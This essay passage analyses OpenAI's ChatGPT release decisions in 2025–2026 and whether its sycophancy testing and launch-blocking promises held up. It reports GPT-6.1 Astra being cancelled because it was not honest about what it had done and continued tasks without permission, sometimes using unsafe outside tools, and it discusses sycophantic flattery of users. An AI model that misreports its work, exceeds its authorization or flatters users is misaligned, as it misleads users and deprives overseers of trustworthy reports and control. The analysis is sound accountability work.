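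TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports that Reddit users were divided in September 2026 over whether ChatGPT had become less sycophantic or its sycophancy had only become harder to detect. Their disagreement doesn't settle the question, but it is roughly what we would expect if Stewart was right that flattery would become more skilful.

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI introduced new default models for ChatGPT. The contents list of the system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), includes no sycophancy test. The card does include simulated conversations about emotional reliance, in which 96.1 per cent of answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the new models, complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI did not count that difference as statistically significant. Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a model can praise a bad business plan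 without encouraging anyone to depend on it. The public therefore has no sycophancy figure for ChatGPT's current default models to compare with GPT-5's 0.052.

### Two launch decisions in 2026

On 28 September 2026, news broke that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was not always honest about what it had done. It also continued tasks without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

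| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI measured | Ability, safety, user ratings and usage, but not sycophancy | Deception and failure to seek authorization, both of which had got worse |
| Who could block the launch | The uneasy expert testers could not, and OpenAI never named the person who approved it | Jain explained the decision, but Pearl does not name who made it |
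| The cost of not launching | A delay to an update that trial users liked | The loss of a model that was less prone to laziness |

The cancellation shows that bad behaviour can now stop a release at OpenAI, even when the model has improved in other ways. Jain described the bad behaviour and the improvements as connected. A model that asks permission at every obstacle will seem lazy, but one that never gives up may go beyond what the user allowed.

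OpenAI also lost fairly little by cancelling, because it had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and customers already had a model less than a month old. A company that releases often loses only a little progress when it abandons one version. This advantage applies before launch as well as after.

But GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier case than HH in one important respect, because customers who let a model act on their behalf have good reason to dislike one that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. Sycophancy is harder to act on because users may reward it. The cancellation therefore doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that users loved but that failed a behaviour test.

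The launch of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August comes closer to that situation. OpenAI had tested it in long simulated conversations about self-harm, with an AI playing a difficult user. The share of answers that broke the company's policy was 9.9 per cent, up from 3.3 per cent for the previous default model, which OpenAI called a statistically significant regression. It launched the model anyway, reporting no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm during online tests, and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

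In both April 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI launched after receiving both a warning and reassuring results from a trial with real users. The second decision was much better informed, because the online test measured bad answers, whereas the A/B test in April 2025 had measured user satisfaction. OpenAI also published the unfavourable result on the day of the launch and warned that its simulations are deliberately difficult, so 9.9 per cent is not the rate in ordinary use. But people rarely discuss self-harm with a chatbot, and outsiders don't know how many such conversations the online test included, so they can't tell whether it outweighed the simulation's result or was too small to confirm it.

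OpenAI's stated idea of a good release has become more cautious. In July 2026, after pausing a model during limited internal use, OpenAI wrote that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", by which it meant restricted, monitored release with the power to pause. OpenAI had the power to pause the April 2025 update, but that release was neither restricted nor monitored.

### Why these releases cannot isolate the effect of frequency

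These cases are weak evidence against frequent updates, even though a small, routine update made ChatGPT much more sycophantic and a large release made it much less so. By August 2025, OpenAI had a sycophancy test and was training against sycophancy, and it had neither in April. If HH had gone through the same test and training, the small update might have turned out well too. The two releases also aren't independent trials, because GPT-5 benefited from what OpenAI learned in April.

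OpenAI kept making small updates. It changed GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, in May and June 2026 and replaced it in August, so less frequent releases probably don't explain the lower sycophancy. Better measurement is a more plausible explanation, though other things changed over the same period, including the models' general ability and the threat of lawsuits.

There are also too few cases to estimate a failure rate. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality in about a year and withdrew one. Even if the updates were independent and equally likely to fail, one failure in five is statistically consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 per cent. We can learn almost nothing about the rate for large releases from a single one that avoided the same failure. "Failure" would also need a consistent definition, because GPT-5 reduced sycophancy but caused a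 backlash that led OpenAI to restore an older model.

The sample is also biased, because outsiders hear about routine updates mainly when they go wrong and about cancelled models when the company or an employee chooses to discuss them.

Comparing test scores across versions would be better than comparing headlines. OpenAI could run its current sycophancy test on every version of GPT-4o it released from May 2024 onwards, including GG and HH, and publish the scores with the release dates. The scores would show whether sycophancy rose gradually with each update or jumped in April 2025. To separate the effect of update frequency from the effect of one company's practices, researchers would need similar records from several developers that update at different rates and use the same test, but no such records are public.

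### The promises of May 2025

The public record is now long enough to check OpenAI's main promises, though much of it comes from OpenAI.

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy before launch with GPT-5, using a test on fixed prompts and a measurement among real users. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (August 2026) lists no sycophancy test in its contents and does not mention sycophancy in its seven opening points, which cover what OpenAI considered most important for that launch. OpenAI may still run the tests privately, but it promised to make them part of its deployment process, and outsiders cannot tell from the later card whether they still are.

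**Behaviour as a reason to block a launch.** The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that OpenAI meant what it said about blocking launches over behaviour. For GPT-6 Astra, the company had also introduced alignment tests that could block even internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before more employees could use the model. These measures responded mainly to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, which is a very different concern from a chatbot's personality. OpenAI has never announced that sycophancy stopped a release. It also launched GPT-5 with statistically significant regressions on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, after judging the sexual exploitation failures to be of low severity. OpenAI evidently weighs bad results, but outsiders don't know how bad a result must be to block a release.

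There is little public sign that OpenAI has used an opt-in alpha phase for ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's account of how it tested GPT-5 for sycophancy mentions early A/B tests, in which the company chooses who gets the new version, but not volunteers who had agreed to try it and report problems. OpenAI had promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so it hasn't clearly broken that promise. Volunteers would be an imperfect check, since people who sign up to test a chatbot are likely to know more about its faults than most users.

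The improvement is easiest to see in OpenAI's release notes, which have become fuller. By 2026 OpenAI was publishing separate scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, and its release notes listed a change to a system prompt. The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log that records corrections to OpenAI's own results. OpenAI also disclosed the self-harm regression in GPT-5.6 Sol when it could have left it out. But it still tells developers that the version behind one of its model names will change regularly, and the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in GPT-5 happened under an unchanged name. A dated, permanent copy of each version would let researchers check what OpenAI writes about it.
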